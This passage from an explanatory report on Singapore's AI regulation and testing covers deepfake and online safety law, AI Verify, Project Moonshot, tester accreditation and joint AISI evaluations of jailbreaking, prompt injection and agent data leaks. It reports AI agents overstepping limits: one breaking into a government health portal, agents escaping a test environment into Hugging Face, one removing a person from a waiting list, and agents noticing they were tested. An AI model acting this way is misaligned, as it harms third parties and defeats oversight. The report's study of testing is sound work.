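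The ban runs only from the issue of the writ of election to the close of polling, and it protects only candidates. A fake video of a minister outside that period would have to come under another law, such as Singapore's misinformation law. The narrow scope makes the ban easier to apply, because officials can quickly check whether a person is a candidate and whether the period has begun. The ban applies to the person who publishes the fake and the service that carries it, whichever tool was used, but it does not regulate the tools themselves.

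### Harmful images and online abuse

The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which Parliament passed in November 2025, works in a similar way. Teo presented it in February 2026 as a response to the use of AI to make images that target women and children. Online services had argued that they were not responsible for creating such content. The government agreed but decided that a service must remove harmful content once notified of it.

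Victims can seek redress in two ways. The first is through the Online Safety Commission, which opened on 29 June 2026. It can order the person who posted the content, the administrator of a group or the platform to take the content down or restrict an account. If an administrator or platform disobeys, the commission can have internet providers block the site in Singapore and have app stores stop distributing the app, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches online safety commission to tackle digital abuse* (2026).

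The second route is a civil claim. A platform is liable if it fails to act within a reasonable time after receiving a victim's notice. *新网络安全委员会正式启动 帮助受害者应对有害内容*, a Chinese-language report from The Business Times, gives the deadlines for 11 large services, including Facebook, Telegram, TikTok and YouTube. They have six hours to respond to a notice about child abuse material or intimate images that expose private parts, 24 hours for other material in those two categories, and 48 hours for all other harms. Courts must award at least S$5,000 for each intimate or child abuse image, but a platform's liability is capped at S$500,000 per case. That is a small sum for the largest technology companies, and the power to block a service is the more serious threat.

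The commission began with five of the 13 harms in the Act: harassment, stalking, doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to harm them), intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. The Straits Times' *OSRA, OCHA, POHA* lists deepfake abuse, the category for fakes in general, among the harms the commission will take on later.

The experience of Renae Cheng, a content creator, suggests why that category matters. In July she described in AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026) how she had spent two years dealing with AI-generated TikTok videos that showed a stranger kissing and groping her. The harasser who made them was overseas and had also sent her rape and death threats. An order from Singapore might have little effect on him, so her best hope would be an order to the platform. But a victim of online harassment must complain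 to the platform and give it 24 hours to respond before going to the commission.

None of the 11 services with fixed deadlines is a chatbot or an image generator. The Act places its duties on those who post, host or administer harmful content, not on a company whose software produced an image that someone else posted. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok, member of Parliament Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require filters and watermarks in high-risk AI tools. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing and that it would update its policies as they matured.

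### Where policy is moving

In a LinkedIn post on 17 September 2026, Teo wrote that AI would in time need arrangements like aviation's, and that the practical work on safeguards had to begin now. The post came during an international argument about whether to slow AI down. Five days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea, while President Trump and China's foreign ministry opposed it.

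The work she described was mostly under way already. The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* reports that she mentioned better ways of testing AI, more technical expertise in government and practical guidance for organisations. Her examples were AI Verify, the Singapore AISI and the Model AI Governance Framework, none of which imposes a legal duty. Her statement is best read as a commitment to prepare for regulation, with no date for introducing it.

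In a more specific written answer on 6 October, Teo told Parliament that the government was studying whether essential services and other high-risk uses of AI needed new safeguards. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* lists the possibilities: more rigorous testing, tighter controls on deployment, stronger regulatory oversight, and evidence that outsiders can verify. The last would be a considerable change because a company that follows the voluntary frameworks can keep its risk assessment private.

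In the same answer, Teo explained why Singapore does not require frontier developers to give the government access to their models. She argued that access alone does not necessarily give a complete picture of the risks, and that a rigid requirement might lead companies to cooperate less or share less information. The government therefore prefers to build close relationships with developers and seek access where appropriate.

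Her first reason shows that access to the model is insufficient, but a government could respond by also requiring more, such as test results and incident reports. Her second reason is stronger for a country of Singapore's size. A developer that disliked the requirement could delay a release there or provide only the legal minimum, and Singapore would lose more from this than the developer would.

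Events the following week somewhat weakened the argument for relying on goodwill. On 13 October, Shanmugam said that he and ministers from other countries had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others for "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong. He mentioned an OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian government health data portal in June. Australia's government did not learn of it for three months. When reporters asked whether the companies had agreed to Singapore's requests, Shanmugam said that they had generally shown "an attitude of cooperation" and that talks were continuing.

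CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had just told Australia's parliament they would welcome laws requiring them to report data breaches by their agents. Both acknowledged that they currently decided for themselves whether to notify the authorities. Their support for such laws weakens the general claim that binding rules make companies less forthcoming, at least where the duty is narrow and the companies are willing to accept it. It does not refute Teo, because reporting a breach is a much smaller demand than handing over a model.

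Shanmugam also favoured controls on who can use the most advanced AI tools, which he compared to powerful weapons. Teo's answer had focused instead on how organisations deploy AI. Singapore could restrict use within its borders, but the developer and its home government mainly decide who gets early access to a frontier model.

The next step for AI agents may be a register. On 4 November, Tin Pei Ling, another member of Parliament, proposed a national register where anyone could check an agent's identity and permissions. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state at MDDI, supported the aim and described several smaller projects. MAS is working with financial institutions and AI companies on a system that would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. GovTech is building an internal register of the agents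 that public bodies use and the officers responsible for them.

IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and two other companies whether the domain name system, the internet's address book, could identify AI agents. The results will help the government decide whether Singapore needs a national register. Lau said in The Straits Times' *S'pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents* that the government would supply common standards or infrastructure where industry cannot fill a gap alone.

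None of this had become an AI bill by early November. CNA's *Introduction of government Bills* (2026) records bills on fisheries and on sentencing for scams on 3 November, and CNA's *Introduction of government Bill* (2026) records one on haze pollution on 4 November. The MAS exercise on agents is the only formal consultation on AI rules with an announced year.

### Are voluntary rules enough?

One argument for voluntary rules is that they can be issued and updated quickly. IMDA published its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and had updated it twice by early June. The online safety law took longer. The government first proposed the commission in 2024, Parliament passed the Act in November 2025, and the commission opened seven months later with fewer than half of its categories in operation.

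Working out what a law should require and building an organisation to enforce it take longer than getting the law through Parliament. The government introduced the haze bill under a Certificate of Urgency, which allows members to debate and pass a bill in the same sitting. MDDI's point about immature testing standards is therefore more persuasive than any general claim that legislation is slow, because a law requiring companies to pass a safety test would achieve little without a reliable test.

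Guidance is also easier to correct than law, and officials have already had to rethink their 2020 view of human approval. If Parliament had made that approval compulsory then, companies might still be complying by having someone routinely click "approve". In July, Alex Yeo, a member of Parliament, asked MDDI whether it would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those on employment. The ministry did not commit to doing so.

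No published figure shows how many companies in Singapore apply the Model AI Governance Framework, how fully they apply it, or how many have tried it and given up. In July 2026, IMDA issued voluntary guidelines asking chatbot providers to publish an "info card" on what a chatbot can do, its limitations and how it uses data. The closest thing to adoption data for these guidelines is a list of names in a news report. Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, DBS, OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe were among those that intended to use the guidelines as a reference over the next 12 months. That intention falls short of compliance, and these are large organisations with reputations to protect. Smaller firms with fewer staff and less to lose may behave differently.

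Some pressure to comply comes from customers. Yee finds that IMDA's frameworks and AI Verify increasingly serve as benchmarks in procurement and contracts. A software company may then have to follow voluntary guidance to sell to a hospital that insists on it. The contract can make the company's promise enforceable by the hospital, but it gives patients no direct claim and doesn't cover products that developers sell directly to the public.

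The lack of penalties matters most when caution is expensive. Most companies will label a chatbot if it costs them little, but a company might not delay a profitable product for another month of tests when its rivals are free to launch. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that voluntary guidance can be more detailed than legislation and still carry no penalty for ignoring it. It also warns against treating a commitment on paper as proof of compliance. This warning applies to statutes too, since a law may change little if there are few inspectors to enforce it.

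Redress is the weakest part of the voluntary approach. A person whose data a company misuses can complain to the PDPC, and the victim of an intimate deepfake may have a claim under the online safety law. But a borrower who suspects that a bank's model treated her unfairly cannot sue under the MAS guidelines, which set out what MAS expects of banks and give customers no rights. Someone who loses money by following a chatbot's advice must rely on the general law of contract or negligence.

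Negligence law is poorly suited to generative AI. To win, a claimant normally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. But a language model's output is partly random and can cause serious harm even when the company has taken every reasonable precaution, in which case the victim would bear the loss. Cai raised this problem in May 2026 and asked whether the government was considering strict liability, which would make the company pay without proof of fault. MDDI (2026) accepted that some risk may remain despite reasonable safeguards. It said the courts could apply existing principles, and that it would consult lawyers, academics and industry on whether these left gaps.

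A stricter law would still have to work against companies based abroad. Under its online safety law, Singapore can put pressure on them by threatening to block their services. This threat is credible against a social network, whose users could go elsewhere, but less so against a frontier model that local banks and hospitals have come to rely on, because blocking it would disrupt them too. This dependence is a good reason for Singapore to seek cooperation first, and also a reason to adopt rules alongside larger markets. Dirk Hartung, a law professor at Singapore Management University, made the argument for following larger markets in The Straits Times' *EU landmark rules for ChatGPT give Singapore the blueprint*, which discusses the European Union's online safety rules for ChatGPT and other services. He said that once companies have built protections for European users, they will struggle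 to claim that they cannot offer the same ones in Singapore.

Singapore also has options between guidance and a comprehensive act. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for private companies. Singapore could start by requiring developers to report serious incidents involving its institutions. This requirement would not depend on a mature safety test, and two leading developers have said they would welcome something similar in Australia.

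## How are AI products tested in Singapore, and who checks the testers?

Singapore has been developing tests for AI products since 2022, and since 2025 it has also been developing a market of firms competent to run them. Most of this work concerns applications, the finished products that organisations provide to their staff or customers. A hospital's chatbot, for example, combines a developer's language model with the hospital's own documents, instructions and filters. The hospital can test the whole product before patients use it, even though it had no say in how the developer trained the model.

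Companies can test their AI products with two free toolkits. AI Verify began as a way to test traditional AI, and Project Moonshot tests applications built on large language models.

### AI Verify: a checklist and three technical tests

IMDA and the PDPC released AI Verify as a trial version in May 2022 and made it open source a year later. It combines process checks, which are questions about how an organisation manages its AI, with technical tests, which use software to measure the model itself. The current checklist dates from May 2025 and also covers generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out 106 checks across 11 principles, but the toolkit has technical tests for only three of the principles.

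| Principle | Process checks | Technical test |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15 | No |
| Explainability | 1 | Yes |
| Reproducibility | 10 | No |
| Safety | 17 | No |
| Security | 14 | No |
| Robustness | 10 | Yes |
| Fairness | 6 | Yes |
| Data governance | 4 | No |
| Accountability | 14 | No |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | No |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 6 | No |

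Each process check links a principle to an outcome, a process and a piece of evidence. Under transparency, one outcome is that users can find out a system's purpose, limits and risks. The process is to write a company policy on what to tell consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. The company records whether it has completed the check and can add an explanation. A completed check is good evidence that the policy exists but weaker evidence that anyone follows it.

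The technical tests require more from the company. Suppose a bank wants to test a model that predicts which borrowers will default. It supplies a saved copy of the model, a set of past loans with known outcomes, and settings such as which column records the borrower's sex. The toolkit treats the model as a black box, feeding in data and studying the predictions without examining the model's internal workings. To test fairness, it might compare how often the model wrongly predicts default for men and for women. To test explainability, it estimates how much each input, such as income, affects the prediction. To test robustness, it alters the data slightly and measures how far accuracy falls. According to the AI Verify Foundation (2023), the toolkit's first version worked only on supervised learning models, which learn from labelled examples to sort cases into categories or predict a number.

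The toolkit then produces a report for the bank to show its customers and business partners, with charts of the test results and a summary of the process checks under each principle. Only an unaltered report from the toolkit counts as an AI Verify report, so the bank cannot remove a bad result and still call it an AI Verify report.

The bank still has a good deal of control over the result. It chooses the data and may carry out the assessment itself. ZDNET's *Singapore touts need for AI transparency in launch of test toolkit* reported in 2022 that IMDA designed AI Verify to check developers' claims about their systems, not to define ethical standards, so the bank also decides how large a gap between men and women is acceptable.

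### Project Moonshot: exam questions and attacks

A default prediction is either right or wrong, but a chatbot can answer the same question well in many ways, and a determined user may get it to produce output it shouldn't. The foundation released Project Moonshot in May 2024 to test such systems. A company needs only an access key to test a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or another large provider. To test its own application, it writes a short piece of code to connect it to Moonshot.

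Moonshot's first method is benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with expected answers or scoring rules. Moonshot includes material from the HELM and Google BIG-bench collections, and companies can add their own benchmarks. An insurer could write several hundred questions about its policies, score its chatbot's answers, and have Moonshot repeat the test whenever developers change the chatbot.

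The other method is red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. They can write the attacks themselves or have Moonshot generate them. A tester might ask the insurer's chatbot for another customer's details, then claim to be an administrator, then hide the same request in an uploaded file. Red teaming can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to include in a benchmark, but benchmarks make it easy to compare one version of a system with the next.

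General benchmarks are a poor guide to a particular product. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. A general-purpose model may make up a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent may then pay the wrong refund. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, said in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that many testing firms may still simply run public datasets or generic attack prompts against a client's system.

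There is also no universal pass mark. Singapore AISI suggests that evaluators first list the failures they would never accept, and have the company fix and retest the product if any of them occurs. For everything else, they can compare the product with its previous version, similar products or a person doing the same job.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

By early 2025, companies had testing tools but little shared experience of using them on real products. Teo announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot in Paris that February to help provide that experience. According to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), the ministry also hoped to build a market for independent testers. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not only the model inside it.

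The pilot brought together 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI and 16 testing firms, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2025). About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including the United States, Britain, France and Taiwan. Twelve of the 17 applications were for employees and five for the public. The applications included an anti-money-laundering assistant, a tool for screening job candidates, an email writer for wealth managers and a chatbot at Changi Airport. Most summarised documents or looked up information in them, and only three used a language model to direct an agent's work.

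The organisations chose which risks to test. The most common was inaccurate or incomplete output, chosen for 15 applications, followed by unsafe content and breaches of industry rules or internal policies, with nine each. Security and improper disclosure of data were chosen for only three each. These priorities suit office tools that summarise documents under human supervision, but they would be a poor starting point for testing an agent that can make payments.

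Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding suitable test data. Real records were often confidential or lacked the correct answers needed for scoring. To test Changi Airport's chatbot, the firm Guardrails AI therefore invented different types of traveller and had a language model write many questions that each might ask. A second firm, PRISM Eval, sent the chatbot thousands of hostile prompts. Because a chatbot that refuses too much can be safe but useless, the airport also measured how often it refused questions that it should have answered.

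Changi General Hospital's application, which summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks, shows how testers can examine the intermediate steps. The testing firm SoftServe began by comparing the application's output with an expert's. It then added a check on the facts the model had extracted from the reports, and another that used ordinary code to apply the medical guideline to those facts. If a recommendation is wrong, the hospital can now tell whether the model misread the report or misapplied the guideline. Medical knowledge also matters in scoring, because a standard measure may give every fact in a summary the same weight, even though a wrong number of polyps could make a colonoscopy summary worthless.

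Experts cannot read thousands of answers, so most testers had another language model do part of the marking. This is quick and cheap, but the marking model makes mistakes. Leigh Bates, a partner at PwC UK, warned in the foundation's report that such a model may be biased if it comes from the same model family as the application it marks. Most testers had people check a sample of the marks.

The tests were also small. Each pair of organisations had only a few weeks, and most testers ran a few hundred cases. An application that passes all of 300 representative tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an application handling 10,000 conversations a day would fail about 100 times a day. Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, estimated in the report that a tester needs about 10,000 prompts to catch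 a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99 per cent confidence. That estimate is too low, because 10,000 prompts give only a 63 per cent chance of seeing the failure even once. Reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000. The correction strengthens his main point that testers have to look for likely failures because they cannot find rare ones just by running more prompts.

IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, which would not want a government body to hold a list of their products' faults. It also means the pilot is much better evidence of how companies test AI than of how safe the 17 applications were.

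### The sandbox and the starter kits

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. It still pairs organisations with testers, but now covers more AI agents and includes more tests for data leaks and prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI will read. Participants do not receive regulatory approval for their products.

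By May 2026, the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest group had 13 applications and the pilot had 17, so the total appears to include the pilot. If so, the sandbox had added only about one application a month. But some of the new applications are more sensitive, including a chatbot that gives children emotional support and another that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and drug doses.

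IMDA turned the lessons into voluntary guidance for companies outside the programme, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. The May 2025 draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The final version, from January 2026, covers five. The kit also describes what a good benchmark or red-teaming exercise looks like, and IMDA is gradually adding the recommended tests to Moonshot.

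A second kit, for AI agents, followed on 14 October 2026. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists its four steps: identifying the risks, designing tests, analysing the results and activity logs, and then monitoring and retesting the agent. At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave several examples of agents behaving in unintended ways. One agent in Australia, asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place might have counted this as a success.

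Testers also have to decide what counts as a correct sequence of actions. If an agent must follow a fixed procedure, they can check that it used the right tools in the right order. Singapore AISI warns that this check would be misleading for a more independent agent, which may reach the goal by a different but equally good route. In that case, the institute recommends checking results along the way, such as whether the agent updated a file correctly, and comparing the agent's actions with its own report of them.

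### Who can I trust as a tester?

A company that lacks the skill to test its own chatbot will also find it hard to judge the firm that offers to do it. When Teo announced an accreditation scheme on 18 May 2026, she said that deployers who are told to get their systems tested naturally ask, "who can I trust as a tester?" Testing firms wanted a scheme as well. Several of those in the pilot had asked for common standards, and Miguel Fernandes of the testing firm Resaro had suggested formal accreditation, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*

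The AI Tester Accreditation Programme opened on 14 October 2026 with five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, runs it. Applicants pay no fee. The foundation checks their technical claims against guidelines such as the Starter Kit, and considers their track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. It accredits each firm only for the types of test the firm has shown it can do. "Accreditation is not intended to suggest that one firm can test everything," Ng said in CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*. Accreditation lasts a year, and firms must then reapply under the standards in force at the time.

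Accreditation gives buyers a shortlist of testing firms that excludes the least competent. Some pilot participants wanted two accredited firms to reach the same verdict on the same chatbot, but that is less certain. In July 2026, Singapore AISI still listed the comparability of results among the unsolved problems in testing applications.

AI testers also have much the same conflict of interest as financial auditors, because the companies they examine pay them. A firm that reports too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. The criteria in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, cover competence and financial health but do not mention this conflict.

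The foundation also has a mixed role, because it judges testing firms while introducing them to customers and wanting their industry to grow. Its parent writes the guidelines it uses to judge them. The first five accredited firms had all taken part in the foundation's pilot. This overlap is hard to avoid in a new field with few qualified firms, and it lets the foundation judge firms whose work it has already seen. The overlap would matter more if a regulator began to require tests by accredited firms, because a mistaken accreditation could then let an unsafe product onto the market with official backing.

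### What do the mappings to foreign standards save a firm?

A Singaporean company that sells software in the United States may have to answer similar questions about its AI twice. To reduce this duplication, IMDA has worked with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on documents called crosswalks, which match items in AI Verify with items in NIST's guidance. They published one for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and another for its generative AI profile in May 2025. The AI Verify Foundation has also mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

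A crosswalk mainly reduces paperwork. If a company has already filed its policy on what to tell users as evidence for AI Verify, its compliance staff can use the crosswalk to see which American items the same document supports, then concentrate on the gaps. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Teo said the 2025 crosswalk would make it easier for businesses to meet their AI safety obligations in both countries.

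Like AI Verify, the NIST framework is voluntary and imposes no obligations. The crosswalk between them does not commit American regulators or customers to accept an AI Verify report. Companies that use the ISO mapping still need an outside audit to get a certificate. The mappings match what organisations ought to do, which is easier than matching test results, because two countries can agree that a chatbot should resist attacks and still use different attacks to test it.

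Singapore is trying to address that second problem through international standards bodies. In April 2026 it announced a proposal for a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the proposal builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the sandbox, and aims to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. If other countries adopt the standard, a company could much more easily justify using one set of tests in several markets. Singapore's testing firms would also benefit, since they already know the methods.

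### Why a good report is not a guarantee

When IMDA launched AI Verify, it stressed that the toolkit could not guarantee a system free of bias or security risks. The foundation now gives a similar warning about products that accredited firms have tested. A tester examines an application at one point in time and for an agreed list of risks. If the airport's supplier replaces the model behind the chatbot a month later, the report no longer describes the product in use. Faults that arise when the chatbot connects to another company's system may also fall outside the list. The organisation that deploys the product remains responsible for any remaining risks.

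Tests of applications reveal even less about the dangerous capabilities of the underlying model. The airport's testers want to know whether the chatbot invents answers or insults travellers, and have no reason to ask whether the model could find unknown flaws in banking software or help someone make a weapon. Hundreds of products could pass their tests while using the same dangerous model. The foundation deliberately focused on applications. It presented the pilot as a shift from model safety to application reliability, and described existing work on model safety as necessary but insufficient.

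Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before there was an application to test. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer had deployed those agents, so accredited firms in Singapore could not have found the problem by testing a customer's product.

Ng made a related point in October, saying that testing individual applications cannot control some risks from frontier AI. IMDA has set up a task force of more than 20 specialists to help telecoms and media companies withstand faster cyberattacks, for example by dividing networks so that one flaw does not disrupt everything. It plans to publish guidelines in the first half of 2027. That work may limit the damage from a dangerous model, but to learn what the model can do, Singapore has to rely on developers' own tests and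 those run by the Singapore AISI and other governments.

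## What has the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested with other countries, and what did it find?

Since late 2024, the Singapore AISI has tested AI models and agents with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and other governments. It has mainly tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English and whether agents mishandle private information during ordinary work. The tests reveal little about the most dangerous capabilities of frontier AI, partly because the institute tested models after their developers had released them.

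### What the institute is

The government created the institute by giving a new role to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre leads the technical work, while IMDA develops policy and deals with foreign governments and their institutes. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the centre has a S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation that began in October 2022. The grant covers all of the centre's work, not only AI safety, and that work includes helping businesses share data safely and training 100 researchers. The institute gives no figures there for its own staff or spending.

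It does not mention any legal powers either, and Singapore does not require frontier developers to give the government access to their models. The institute can download open-weights models, pay to use commercial ones, and ask developers for anything more.

Besides testing, the institute studies how AI affects people, including emotional dependence on AI and the habit of handing mental work to it. In smaller, separate projects, it worked with Japan to translate local safety tests into other languages and with Canada to examine whether AI graders are consistent across languages.

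### The International Network

The institute has done most of its joint testing within the International Network. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation founded the network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

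In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when members met in Seoul in July 2026. The guide is for outside evaluators who run automatically graded tests. It refers them to two Singaporean tools, IMDA's Starter Kit and Project Moonshot, and tells them to check automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample. It does not cover red teaming, and it leaves the special problems of testing agents to other publications.

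Singapore has played an unusually large part in the joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) coded each member's role in the three exercises the network had published. In all three, the lead institutes, which always included Singapore's, also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The first exercise was a pilot that Singapore ran with the American and British institutes in November 2024. Singapore has therefore helped decide how other governments measure frontier models, although it builds none itself.

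### Ten languages and five kinds of harm

After the pilot, Singapore led a test of two open-weights models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented the work in Paris in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which lists Japan and Britain as leads alongside Singapore. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

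The testers started with 699 English prompts from public collections. Of these, 251 were attempts at jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Privacy accounted for 148, and intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime for 100 each. Some of the prompts were harmless questions that a good model should answer. Translators produced more than 6,000 new prompts, working partly from machine translations that native speakers checked.

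The Singapore AISI gave the prompts to both models and had a third model grade the answers. People from the participating institutes then graded the same answers. An acceptable answer had to be relevant and do nothing to enable harm. Where the human and automated grades differed, the human grade counted.

Averaged across the languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which score. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result.

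Some gaps were larger than the averages suggest. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest overall, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points. On privacy, both models scored lower in English than in their best other language, one by about 8 points and the other by about 14.

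A shortage of text for models to learn from explains some of the failures, but not all of them. Made-up or meaningless answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. One reply to a Telugu question about a man in Yokohama switched to English and described where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. But Japanese, which has plenty of text online, still had some of the worst jailbreaking results. A company therefore has to test its chatbot in a language, because it cannot safely predict the chatbot's behavior from how much text in that language is online.

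The test also found that an automated grader disagreed with human graders on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was 18.9 per cent in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. They disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the test would need. The automated grader accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, while the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test. A company that relied on the automated grader alone could therefore overestimate its product's safety.

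Human graders also had difficulties, partly because what counts as harmful depends on where the user lives. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong readers but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts meant to test misuse no longer did. Graders could also miss refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, because the models tended to avoid a blunt "no", which would seem rude.

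The percentages are only a rough guide. They come from a single run in each language, although repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar answers. Most languages had few graders. Many prompts were close translations that kept foreign names and references, and people in Kuala Lumpur or Nairobi might phrase a dangerous request quite differently.

### From chatbots to agents

In July 2025, the network reported on a test of AI agents. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

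For Singapore's strand, the testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Compared with the earlier exercise, this one added Hindi and dropped Malay and Cantonese. One agent ran on a large closed-weights model and the other on a smaller open-weights one. Both used simulated tools, such as email and file storage, so their mistakes could do no damage.

The tasks were of three kinds. In some, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as another person's chat history, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In others, the request was innocent but a file or web page contained a prompt injection, which the agent had to ignore while finishing the job. The remaining tasks had a hidden hazard but no attacker. For instance, a user might ask the agent to publish a list of social media posts, one of which contained a password. The agent could pass by leaving out the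 password or asking the user what to do.

The stronger agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 per cent depending on the language. The weaker one averaged 23 per cent. These scores are far below those for chatbots in the earlier exercise, but the models, tasks and languages were different. The low pass rates reflect incompetence as well as harmful behaviour, because an agent failed an innocent task if it refused to do it or could not work the tools. About 30 per cent of the innocent tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry them out. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each kind of situation separately.

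The stronger agent did better in English, but the weaker one did not. With only 156 tasks per language, a score near 46 per cent could easily be eight points too high or too low by chance, so small differences between languages mean little.

Automated grading worked less well for agents than for chatbots. Two models graded the agents' work, and depending on the language, one model's grades differed from human grades on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other's on 23 to 41 per cent. The agents passed about 35 per cent of tasks overall, so marking every task as failed would have differed from human grades about as often as these models did in their worst languages.

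The automated graders were usually too lenient. One task told the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the graders classified the task as innocent. In other cases, an agent started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had already begun to help, but some automated graders passed it because the agent had not finished.

Some agents' output also showed that they had recognised the test as a simulation. In English, this happened at least twice with the stronger agent and five times with the weaker one. One agent, asked to create a false identity and use it in an official application, did so and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. Its compliance is hard to interpret because it might have refused a request that looked real. Unrealistic tools partly explain why agents recognised the simulation. For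 example, the simulated version of the code-sharing site GitHub rejected a common form of search that works on the real site.

In the cybersecurity strand, the British, Australian and European Union teams studied how testing methods affect results. They gave two open models hacking exercises from two public collections, ten times each, and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, and increasing the computing budget stopped improving results fairly early. The choice of exercises affected the results most, so readers learn little from a claim that a model can or cannot hack unless they also know how hard the test was.

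Each model was inconsistent on about half of the exercises in this strand's easier collection, solving them on some attempts and failing them on others. Testers in Singapore's strand ran each task only once in each language. If its results were similarly inconsistent, many individual passes and failures would have changed in a second run.

### What happened when Korea and Singapore ran the same test?

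Adan and colleagues (November 2026) found no network exercise more recent than the one on agents. The Singapore AISI continued the work with South Korea's institute. The agent exercise had suggested that agents have difficulty handling sensitive data even when nobody is trying to steal it, so the two institutes designed a test with no attackers. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

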